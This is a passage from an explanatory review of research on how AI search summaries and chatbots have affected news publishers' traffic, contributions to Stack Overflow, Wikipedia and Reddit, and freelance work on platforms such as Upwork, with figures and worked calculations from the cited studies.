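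*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a smaller loss from a separate survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association of premium publishers. The median member's Google Search referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. Well-known publishers dominate this group, so the result fits Chartbeat's figures for large sites better than those for small ones.

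The losses have continued in 2026. Google search visits to publishers fell 40% in Chartbeat's latest annual figure, which Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. The figure covers hundreds of publishers from July 2025 to July 2026, and the fall was twice as steep as in the year before, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. A publisher whose search visits fell by about 20% and then by 40% would be left with about 48% of its original visits. Ziff Davis, which is suing OpenAI, said its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

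*Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) lists the share of North American pageviews that came from search in each quarter from the start of 2025: 21%, 20%, 21%, 16%, 13%, 13% and 12%. Most of the fall took place in the six months after the third quarter of 2025. A gradual change in readers' habits would normally produce a smoother decline, so the drop fits better with a change by Google. Google could have shown more summaries, pushed users towards AI Mode or introduced a new ranking formula that had nothing to do with AI.

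Search's share fell from 21% to 12% in a year, a drop of 43%. The experiment implies that AI Overviews were reducing websites' organic clicks by about 16% in early 2026, and some of that reduction must have happened before that one-year period. Summaries may reduce clicks more for news sites than for other websites, or more on phones than on desktop computers, the only devices in the experiment. But unless one of those differences is very large, AI Overviews alone don't account for most of the recent decline. The browsing panels suggest that some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, which reduces visits from search independently of the summaries.

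Chatbots replace few of the visits that publishers have lost. Pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled over 2025, but Chartbeat found that all chatbots together still brought in less than 1% of pageviews. This figure doesn't measure how many people get their news from chatbots, because publishers' sites don't record people who read an answer without clicking through.

### Why blocking AI crawlers can backfire

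Publishers can ask AI companies not to use crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, on their sites. Abu-Fadel writes that 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by late 2023. Some crawlers collect text to train models, and blocking them doesn't reduce a publisher's visits today. Others fetch a page when a user asks a question, and if a publisher blocks these, the chatbot can't cite the page or link to it.

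If a local newspaper blocks the crawlers that chatbots use to answer questions, a chatbot asked why a bridge has closed can still answer from a rival's report. The reader doesn't know that the first newspaper is missing from the answer, so she has no reason to visit it, and any clicks go to the rival. Blocking would help if no other outlet had the story, or if the reader specifically wanted that newspaper. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA therefore suggests protecting premium journalism from crawlers and leaving freely available articles open to them.

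Reid wrote that websites always control how Google uses their content, but Penske Media, which sued Google in September 2025, says publishers have to supply their articles to AI Overviews or give up search traffic. The UK's competition authority has proposed a separate opt-out for these summaries. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would restore many visits. If one publisher opts out, Google can still write a summary from other people's pages and place it above that publisher's link. The publisher would also lose any clicks from inside the summary, which made up about 8% of the total in their data. An opt-out would work better if enough publishers used it to make Google's summaries noticeably worse, but no single newspaper can do that.

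The effect of blocking crawlers is hard to measure from traffic records alone. Publishers choose whether to block, and those that do may already be losing readers or negotiating a licence. A difference-in-differences comparison with publishers that didn't block only partly corrects for this. Some records also count crawlers as visitors, so a site that blocks them may appear to lose traffic without losing any readers.

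### Lost clicks, lost readers and lost revenue

Someone who reads a search summary about a strike instead of clicking through to a newspaper's article may still open that newspaper's app every day. Chartbeat's totals suggest that this is common. Average weekly pageviews across its network fell 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Chartbeat considers that drop normal because 2024 was a year of major elections, and in its reports for 2026 it describes overall traffic as steady.

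But the totals count pages, not people. If a site loses 1,000 people who each read one article from Google, and 500 regular readers open two more articles each, its pageviews stay the same although its audience has shrunk. Chartbeat reports that internal traffic, where readers arrive from another page on the same site, rose from about 38% of pageviews at news sites in 2024 to about 41% by the end of 2025. If total traffic was 6% lower by then, the number of internal pageviews grew by only about 1%. Visits from emails, apps and private messages grew substantially, from 7% of traffic to 10%.

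Other measurements of total traffic look worse. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses data from the analytics firm Similarweb, in which visits to top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, when people read far more news than usual, and August is a summer month. Comparing one August with another would give better evidence of AI's effect.

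The income a publisher loses with each click depends on how it earns money. Suppose a site has a million pageviews a month, 210,000 of them from search, and summaries reduce those search visits by 16%, or about 34,000. At a hypothetical advertising rate of $10 per thousand pageviews, the site loses $340 a month. If one in 2,000 of the lost visits would have led to a $100 subscription, it also loses 17 subscriptions, worth $1,700. A newspaper that depends on search to find new subscribers could therefore lose more money than one would estimate from its pageviews, and it might not notice for months. However, the experiment found no clear loss of clicks from people searching for something to buy, and review sites that earn commissions on sales depend on those clicks.

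A publisher that runs its own AI search keeps its readers whether or not they click on a cited article. In the Washington Post's trial, the AI answer could cite up to five articles, all from the Post's own collection.

Publishers have blamed falling search traffic for job cuts. Business Insider's visits from organic search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, two years into that decline, so the summaries can explain at most the last year of it.

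## Contributions to Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit

Volunteers write nearly everything on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, on Wikipedia, and on the discussion site Reddit. All three sites record visits and the date of each question, answer, edit or comment, so researchers can measure whether people are writing less as well as reading less, while a publisher's traffic record covers only reading. Most of the three sites' records are free to download, so researchers can also check one another's results, which they can't do with chatbot logs.

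The records don't show how much people would have contributed without AI. Post counts also include AI-generated text that people pasted in, which Stack Overflow banned in December 2022 but can't reliably detect.

### The fall in posts on Stack Overflow

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), the earliest such study, came out eight months after ChatGPT. It compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two serve programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, although some people reached it with software that hides their location. The other two are forums for university and research mathematics. The free ChatGPT of the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams, so it was a poor replacement for either forum.

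The revised version, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, uses this difference-in-differences equation:

log(posts on a site in a week) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for some sites being larger than others, and the week effect accounts for events such as Christmas that reduce posting everywhere. β captures whatever happened only to Stack Overflow after the release. The estimate was −0.163, and e^−0.163 is 0.85, so Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts over the first six months than it would otherwise have had (95% interval 5% to 24%). The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. In the raw data, weekly posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000.

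del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound, since some people in Russia and China did use ChatGPT and some posts on Stack Overflow were machine-written. That holds only if the comparison sites would otherwise have moved in parallel with Stack Overflow. War and sanctions disrupted the lives of Russian programmers in 2022, but the result survived when the researchers dropped the Russian and Chinese sites.

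The researchers also checked whether the posts that disappeared were the bad ones, using each post's score from reader votes after five weeks. If people had taken mainly poor questions to ChatGPT, the share of questions with negative scores should have fallen, but it stayed flat. The share with positive scores rose slightly for a while, and scores for answers did not change.

These estimates describe the ChatGPT of early 2023 and are now history. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the site's own counts:

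| Year | New questions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

Programmers asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. These counts exclude deleted questions, and deletions can noticeably change the count for a recent month. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but a later count found 3,314, a difference too small to affect the overall decline.

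The original comparison can't be repeated for these later years because the four comparison sites no longer show what would have happened without AI. Better models have reached Russia and China, and chatbots have become good at mathematics. Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* lists the 2023 moderators' strike as another possible cause of the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the earlier decline by extending its trend forward, and finds that by November 2025 questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below that trend. Extending a trend for three years is risky, but the fall sped up as AI coding tools improved, long after the strike had ended, so substitution is the most likely explanation for most of it.

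### Fewer answers and fewer newcomers

Losing questions, answers and new members harms a site in different ways. If nobody posts a question, the problem never becomes public. A question stays unanswered if the people who could answer it have left. If newcomers stop joining, the site loses some of the people who would have answered questions years later.

Answers fell faster than questions in the first six months. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a 10% fall in questions alone, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 1% rise, and a 15% fall in all posts. Stack Overflow received about 1.4 answers per question around that time, so questions made up 42% of posts and answers 58%. The fall in answers, *x*, then follows from

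0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × *x* = 15%

which gives about 19%. Each question therefore received roughly a tenth fewer answers. This is a rough figure because the estimate for questions is so uncertain.

Experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer programmers visit the site. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found a similar pattern in data up to November 2023. They defined "producers" as people with at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT's release, at least 80% of them answers, and 2.2% of users qualified. After the release, producers asked as many questions as before but each wrote about 0.2 fewer answers a week, from a baseline of nearly four.

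Kim and colleagues also report that "consumers", whose posts had been at least 80% questions, asked less and answered more on average. They suggest that AI helped some of these people write answers they could not have written before. But in their breakdown, the number of consumers who answered anything fell from 7,308 before the release to 3,413 after it, so consumers as a group almost certainly wrote fewer answers. The average rose partly because occasional answerers had left. Some of the drop in answerers would have happened anyway, because many people chosen for being active one year are less active the next.

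Waiting times also grew on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site for Ethereum blockchain programmers. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 to 12.8 hours. AI may explain both changes, but not the loss of the site's experts. Users with the highest reputation scores wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last month of that period.

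Researchers disagree about how newcomers responded to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time contributors fell by only 8%, compared with about 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for people with more than 100. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. The first team counted earlier posts and the second used account age, so someone who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is a newcomer by the first measure and an old member by the second. Burtch and colleagues also differed in comparing Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier.

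The later collapse makes this disagreement less important. In the year before ChatGPT, 926,739 people posted at least one question or answer on Stack Overflow. Users posted 108,981 questions in 2025, so at most that many people, including newcomers, asked one.

### Whether people stopped asking only the easy questions

A more hopeful reading is that programmers now ask chatbots their routine questions but still ask one another about hard or new problems. Many routine questions already had answers on the site, so the public would lose little if people stopped asking them there.

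Han and colleagues offer the best evidence for this reading. Four people graded 324 questions about the programming language Python as basic, intermediate or advanced. The researchers then used a language model to grade 54,600 randomly sampled Python questions from November 2020 to November 2025. The basic share fell from 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. The basic share fell mainly in the most heavily discussed topics, where chatbots had the most training text. In rarely discussed topics, the fall was not statistically clear.

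But these are shares of a much smaller total. The table starts with 100 questions before ChatGPT and applies two estimates of the overall fall. The 80% estimate is the fall relative to the earlier trend. The 97% estimate is the raw fall from an average month in 2022 to December 2025, so it includes losses that would have happened without AI.

| | Before ChatGPT | Volume 80% lower | Volume 97% lower |
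|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| Basic | 33 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Advanced | 15 | 11 | 1.6 |

Stack Overflow lost nearly all its basic questions and between a quarter and nine tenths of its advanced ones. The higher figure assumes that Python questions fell as fast as questions on the site as a whole.

The grades are uncertain. The researchers checked the model's grades against only the 124 questions on which all four people agreed, which were probably the easiest to classify. Programmers may also now try a chatbot first and then post a longer, more detailed question that looks advanced. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, the share of questions that included an error trace, the program's record of where it failed, rose from 10.2% to 15.1% after 2022. A more mechanical measure, the number of decision points in the posted code, rose by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend across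 13 languages, while the share of advanced questions more than tripled.

Difficulty is also different from novelty, since a beginner's question about a software library released last month may be easy to answer even if nobody has answered it in public yet. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that counted a question as novel if it combined technical topics in a way that was new to the site. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month. Questions with new combinations rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, offsetting only about a sixth of the loss.

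That small gain has since disappeared. If 1,672 questions were 3.9% of the total, people had been asking about 43,000 questions with new combinations of topics each month. The whole site received 3,314 questions in December 2025, so even if all of them combined topics in a new way, the monthly number would have fallen by 92%.

Duplicate posts can't explain much of the loss either, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that they made up only 3% of all posts. The hopeful interpretation fits the first year after ChatGPT fairly well, but by the end of 2025 programmers had also stopped posting most of their hard and new questions.

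### Readers and editors of Wikipedia

Wikipedia separates reading from writing more clearly than Stack Overflow does, because it publishes monthly counts of views and edits for every article. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, reasoned that ChatGPT should draw people away mainly from articles it could have written itself. They gave GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, the title of each article and had it write an encyclopedia entry. Another model then converted both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

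similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. The researchers classed articles scoring above the median as similar and the rest as dissimilar, then compared how each group's views and edits changed from the year before ChatGPT's release to the year after.

In the first six months of an article's life, similar articles lost about 29,000 views a month relative to dissimilar ones (95% interval 15,500 to 42,500), which is clear evidence of a drop in readership. They also lost about 7 edits a month, but the evidence for this drop is weak because the interval runs from 14 fewer edits to a slight increase.

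Lyu and colleagues studied only popular, fairly new articles, which leaves out millions of others. They started with articles that had been among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month, because obscure pages get so few views and edits that their monthly counts fluctuate widely. They then kept the 2,206 that people had created since January 2020. Within this sample, the gap in views shrank as articles got older, and the gap in edits was no longer detectable once the analysis included articles more than ten months old. Lyu and colleagues do not test why, but volunteers probably do most of the writing soon after an article appears, which leaves fewer edits to lose later.

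The gap opened mostly because dissimilar articles gained views and edits after ChatGPT's release, while similar ones hardly changed. ChatGPT may have kept similar articles from sharing in a general rise. But GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so it would usually have written a poor entry about an event in 2023. Articles about recent news would therefore tend to count as dissimilar, and a busy year for news could widen the gap even if nobody had replaced Wikipedia with ChatGPT.

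Human pageviews across Wikipedia were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures reported in Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). The figure depends on telling people from bots, and the foundation found that a spike of visits from Brazil in May 2025 came from bots. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion bot views in 2025, against an average of about 185 billion human views a year over the past decade. If the filters mistook even one bot view in twenty for a person, the human count would be more than 2% too high.

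The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, cites Similarweb data showing that visits to Wikipedia fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer doubts that AI is the main cause and blames a generation that scrolls through fragments instead of reading articles. The AI summaries in Google's search results probably explain part of the loss, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia with other languages and estimate that the summaries reduced pageviews by about 15%.

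404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". This is plausible because most editors start out as readers. But existing editors may carry on after casual readers leave, so a fall in edits could take years to appear. The uncertain result for edits in 2023 therefore doesn't rule out a later decline.

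### Reddit after ChatGPT

Burtch and colleagues found no fall in posts to Reddit's programming communities in the months after ChatGPT's release, in contrast to Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 communities where people ask for facts or advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same months a year later, posts to the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the hobby ones, with a 95% interval from a 3% fall to a 14% rise.

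Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. The calculation should have found no effect at those dates, but it found large ones for some kinds of community. Posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at the same rate for at least five years, so the fall does not show substitution.

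Total posts could hold steady while human posting fell if AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that estimates how machine-like a text is. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. A rise of about 5 points would have been needed to offset the 8% decline reported by an earlier Reddit study. With the software at its least sensitive calibration, they can't quite rule out a rise that large.

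Burtch and colleagues think that social ties protect Reddit, since a chatbot is a poor substitute for other people's company. This explanation fits hobby groups better than r/legaladvice, where most people want an answer. Stack Overflow may also have been easier to leave, because programmers who had been poorly received there had a good reason to prefer a chatbot. PPC Land mentions a study of 968 posts by new users on the site, 49% of which were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation.

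### AI Overviews, AI Mode and Reddit's comments

Google's AI search links to the pages it summarises, so it can send people to a discussion as well as keep them away. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied this on Reddit, whose adult communities Google lists in ordinary search results but does not allow AI Overviews to cite. They compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. Their starting point for measuring the effect was 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews from the United States to six more countries.

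The number of comments rose by 12.0% and the number of commenters by 12.4% in the general communities, relative to the adult ones. There was no clear change in the number of new posts. AI Overviews seem to have brought more people into existing discussions without leading them to start more.

Zhang and colleagues expected the effect to depend on what people wanted to know. A summary can fully answer someone who wants the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may prefer to read the whole discussion. The researchers had a language model classify a community as fact-based if a reader could get most of its value from the posts alone, without the comments, and as experience-based otherwise.

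They then extended the data to December 2025 to include the conversational AI Mode, which Google released worldwide on 21 August 2025. The table adds up their estimates of the extra comments per community per day, relative to adult communities before August 2024:

| Type of community | After AI Overviews | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Experience-based | 17.2 | 4.6 |

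AI Overviews helped experience-based Reddit communities more than twice as much as fact-based ones. AI Mode removed that advantage in the number of comments, presumably because people could now ask Google for the details they used to look for on Reddit. Experience-based communities kept about 40% of their advantage in the number of people commenting. Both kinds of community still had more comments than they would have had without AI search.

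The AI Overviews estimate is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests. Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in adult communities. The estimated effect of 12.6 comments adds the rise to the fall, so more than a quarter of it comes from the decline in adult communities. If something unrelated to Google caused that decline, the true effect is smaller. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the result for comments would no longer be statistically significant if, after August 2024, the groups had drifted apart for other reasons by more than 30% of their largest earlier divergence.

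The AI Mode result has a different weakness in that it rests on about four months of data. The gain in comments held steady until July 2025 and dropped only after the worldwide release, which fits a change in Google's product better than a slow change in habits. But any other change by Google or Reddit that August would produce the same pattern if it affected general communities more than adult ones.

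## Demand for freelance work

People answer questions on Stack Overflow and Reddit for free, but businesses pay freelancers for each piece of work on Upwork and Fiverr. A fall in demand on these two sites therefore appears in their records as lost income.

A client on Upwork posts a job with a description and either a fixed budget or an hourly rate, and freelancers send proposals. The client can also search freelancers' profiles and invite one of them. Upwork records each contract's title, dates, price and rating. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses the records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

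Clients can replace freelancers with AI quickly because freelance contracts are short. A company that employs a translator may wait until she retires to decide whether it still needs one, but a client who hires a translator for each document can decide each time. According to *AI's first substitution*, an article by Ramp, which makes software for managing business spending, freelancers are also exposed because businesses owe them no severance pay and mostly buy well-defined tasks from them, such as a logo or a blog post. Freelance records can therefore give an early sign of what AI replaces, but they are a poor guide to how many employees will lose their jobs, since an employee usually does many tasks that are harder to separate.

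### Deciding which jobs are exposed

To make a difference-in-differences comparison, researchers must first rate each job's exposure, meaning how much its tasks overlap with what AI systems can do.

The most common method uses an existing index of occupations. A widely used one comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024). Its basic score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a worker could finish in half the time or less, at the same quality, with a language model alone. Siddiq and Zhang had a language model match Upwork's 102 job subcategories to the occupations in this index. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. These scores measure how much faster the work could go, not who benefits. A translator who works twice as fast may take on more jobs, or she may lose jobs to clients who use a chatbot themselves.

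An index also gives every job in an occupation the same score. Two early studies of freelancing avoided this by sorting the job posts themselves. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu grouped posts with similar descriptions and judged which groups AI could automate. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues sorted posts into 116 clusters of skills and had a language model label each cluster as substitutable, complementary or unaffected. The labels may reflect some hindsight, because a model trained after ChatGPT's release has probably been exposed to reports of which freelancers were losing work.

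The most detailed method uses a language model to rate each job advertisement separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does this for ordinary American job vacancies by rating the tasks in each advertisement. It can therefore separate two changes that an occupation index would combine. Employers may advertise fewer copywriting jobs, or they may keep advertising them but ask for editing instead of first drafts.

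All of these ratings are predictions, and they can be badly wrong. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) scored the tasks in four freelance occupations on traits such as how easily a task splits into parts and how much it depends on context. He used these scores to calculate how vulnerable each occupation's income was, on a scale from −1 to 1. He also asked freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, how much they worried about losing work to AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

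| Occupation | Predicted vulnerability | Average worry |
|---|---|---|
| Web and software development | 0.37 | 2.00 |
| Transcription | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Writing | 0.05 | 2.44 |

Writers had the lowest predicted vulnerability and worried most. Their score is low because Latif counted unpaid work, such as writing proposals to clients, as a place where AI helps. Paid writing tasks scored 0.32 and unpaid ones −0.45, and unpaid tasks made up 35% of the work:

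0.65 × 0.32 − 0.35 × 0.45 ≈ 0.05

Faster proposals help one freelancer win a job from another without creating new jobs. Only 41 people answered the question about worry, so the order of the averages could partly be chance, and Latif did his fieldwork in 2024. Still, data from the platforms support the writers more than they support the model.

### The first estimates and why they differ

The best-known estimates describe the AI systems of 2022 and 2023, not current ones. Two studies sorted job posts, and a third, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), tracked individual freelancers on Upwork.

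| Study | What the researchers counted | Comparison | Change after the AI tools came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.4 million job posts, July 2021 to July 2023 | Jobs that need more manual work | Writing and coding −21%, writing alone more than −30%, image creation −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Over 3 million job posts | The trend expected without ChatGPT | Substitutable skills −20% to −50%, no fall in total posts |
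| Hui and colleagues | Freelancers' monthly contracts and earnings | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Contracts about −2%, earnings about −5% |

The largest of these estimates of market loss comes from the narrowest categories. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarises this research, Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest falls in short jobs. For example, if clients post 40 short and 60 long translation jobs a week, and short jobs fall by half and long jobs by a tenth, translation jobs fall by 26% overall. Including a large category that barely changed would make the overall percentage fall smaller still.

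Because the categories are narrow, half the jobs in a cluster can disappear without a fall in total posts. If substitutable skills make up a tenth of all posts and half of those posts disappear, the total falls by 5%, which modest growth elsewhere can offset. Teutloff and colleagues found such growth in machine learning and chatbot development, although beginners in those fields lost work.

The estimated effect of AI also depends on the comparison group. If posts for writing jobs fall by 17% while posts for manual jobs rise by 5%, writing posts have fallen by 21% relative to manual ones (0.83 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.79). The loss due to AI is 21% if writing posts would also have grown by 5% without it, and 17% if they would have stayed flat.

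Hui and colleagues' much smaller figures probably come partly from counting per freelancer rather than across the whole market. Qiao, Rui and Xiong's *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) measured both on one platform. It found that, relative to construction design, the average business writer took on 7.6% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, while completed jobs across the whole business writing market fell by 24%.

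Some of that gap comes from how researchers calculate the change. Many freelancers have no jobs in a given month, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers commonly use log(1 + jobs). With this formula, a drop from one job to none counts as a 50% fall instead of 100%, and a drop from three jobs to two counts as 25% instead of 33%. Estimates that average over many people with little work can therefore understate the percentage of jobs lost.

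Hui and colleagues also found that good ratings did not protect freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes their result as suggestive evidence that experienced, top-rated freelancers were harmed most. One plausible reason is that clients pay good writers extra to avoid bad writing, and ChatGPT made passable writing nearly free.

### When AI first adds work and then removes it

Qiao, Rui and Xiong reported that translators lost work after ChatGPT's release while web developers gained it. They explain both results with one model, in which better AI lowers freelancers' costs but also gives clients less reason to hire them.

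In the model, *n* freelancers offer the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job, so a job that costs a freelancer *c* in time and effort without AI costs her (1 − *a*)*c* with it. Each freelancer chooses how many jobs to supply, *q*, and the price settles at

*p* = *S*(*a*) − *b* × (total jobs supplied)

Here *b* measures how quickly the price drops as supply grows, and *S*(*a*) measures how much clients want to hire freelancers at all. *S* falls as AI improves, because more clients do the job themselves. Solving the model gives each freelancer

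*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

An improvement in AI raises *q* if the cost it saves is larger than the demand it removes. Qiao, Rui and Xiong assume that demand falls slowly at first and then faster, as clients learn from one another and software companies build tools for particular jobs. The two effects therefore balance at one level of AI, the *inflection point*. Freelancers gain from each improvement before that point and lose from each one after it.

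As an invented example, let *c* be 40, *b* be 1, *n* be 9 and *S*(*a*) be 100 − 50*a*². Each freelancer then does 6 jobs when AI can do none of the tasks, 6.8 when it can do 40% of them, and 5 when it can do all of them. The price per job falls from 46 to 30.8 to 5. As AI goes from doing none of the tasks to 40% of them, each freelancer's profit rises even though each job pays less, because the cost of doing a job falls by more than the price.

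On this account, ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development, where it could check code but not plan and finish a site. To test this, Qiao, Rui and Xiong matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, and followed them from May 2022 to October 2023. Translators took on 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, while web developers took on 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

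The 66.5% figure also comes from using the logarithm of earnings. Going from nothing to $600 in a month raises that logarithm about nine times as much as going from $600 to $1,200. The figure therefore mostly reflects web developers having some paid work in more months, and their total income almost certainly rose by much less than 66.5%.

Using construction design as the comparison is a bigger problem. Qiao, Rui and Xiong extended their test to 13 markets, and ten of them gained relative to construction design. Photographers gained most, taking on 24% more jobs, although ChatGPT can't take photographs and the occupation index rates photography as almost unexposed. More likely, construction design was shrinking for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, perhaps because higher interest rates slowed building. If photography shows what happened in markets that ChatGPT didn't affect, then web developers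 lost about 14% of their jobs relative to those markets, and translators lost more than the 9.0%. That would agree with Demirci and colleagues, who found a fall in coding work. The calculation is rough because the researchers matched each market to a different set of construction designers.

The model also implies that once a market begins to lose work, it can't return to gaining it. Qiao, Rui and Xiong tested this by estimating the effect of GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023, separately from that of the first ChatGPT. No market went from losing work to gaining it. But only three of the 13 markets (translation, business writing and language tutoring) had lost work after the first release. GPT-4's estimated effect was negative in seven markets, and seven markets picked at random would include all three about one time in eight. Four other markets moved from gains to losses, as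 the model allows, but the evidence for the losses was weak in two of them and absent in the other two.

The inflection point is still a useful idea because it explains why a market that grew with the AI of 2023 may shrink with the AI of 2026, but data from 2023 can't show where that point lies for each occupation.

### What clients now pay for

Siddiq and Zhang estimate that after ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. The gap was 9.6% in the year to March 2026. Both figures probably understate the percentage loss because they are based on log(1 + contracts) and the typical freelancer had no contract in more than half of the quarters. The data also leave out everyone who had closed their account by March 2026.

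Their main question was whether clients had started to treat freelancers as interchangeable. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts a freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information on her profile:

- how she describes herself, including her title and skills
- her education, past employment and portfolio
- her ratings and feedback from earlier clients
- her hourly rate

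They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to predicting contracts. For the hourly rate, for example, they predicted contracts with and without it, alongside every possible combination of the other three kinds, and averaged the differences. In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the three kinds of information about skill fell by 7.8% relative to an unexposed category, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

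These figures are weaker evidence about skill than they seem, because a profile that describes an experienced legal translator reveals her occupation as well as her experience. When clients hire fewer translators, such a profile predicts fewer contracts, even if the clients who still hire translators value experience as much as before.

Siddiq and Zhang also split freelancers into halves according to how much their profiles had helped them before ChatGPT. Freelancers with stronger profiles had always won more contracts, but after the release this advantage shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the final year. Clients in exposed categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers, by 7.9% in the final year, though the estimate for the whole period was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People who do unusually well in one period often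 do less well in the next, which would narrow the gap, but that should happen in unexposed categories too. Together with Hui and colleagues' result, this makes it fairly likely that a strong reputation is now worth less in writing and translation than it was in 2022.

Interviews suggest one way price has become more important. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) spoke to 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Of these, 21 used AI in their work, and 16, including 13 of the AI users, said it was replacing freelance work. Hasan describes an *adoption bind*, in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and pays less.

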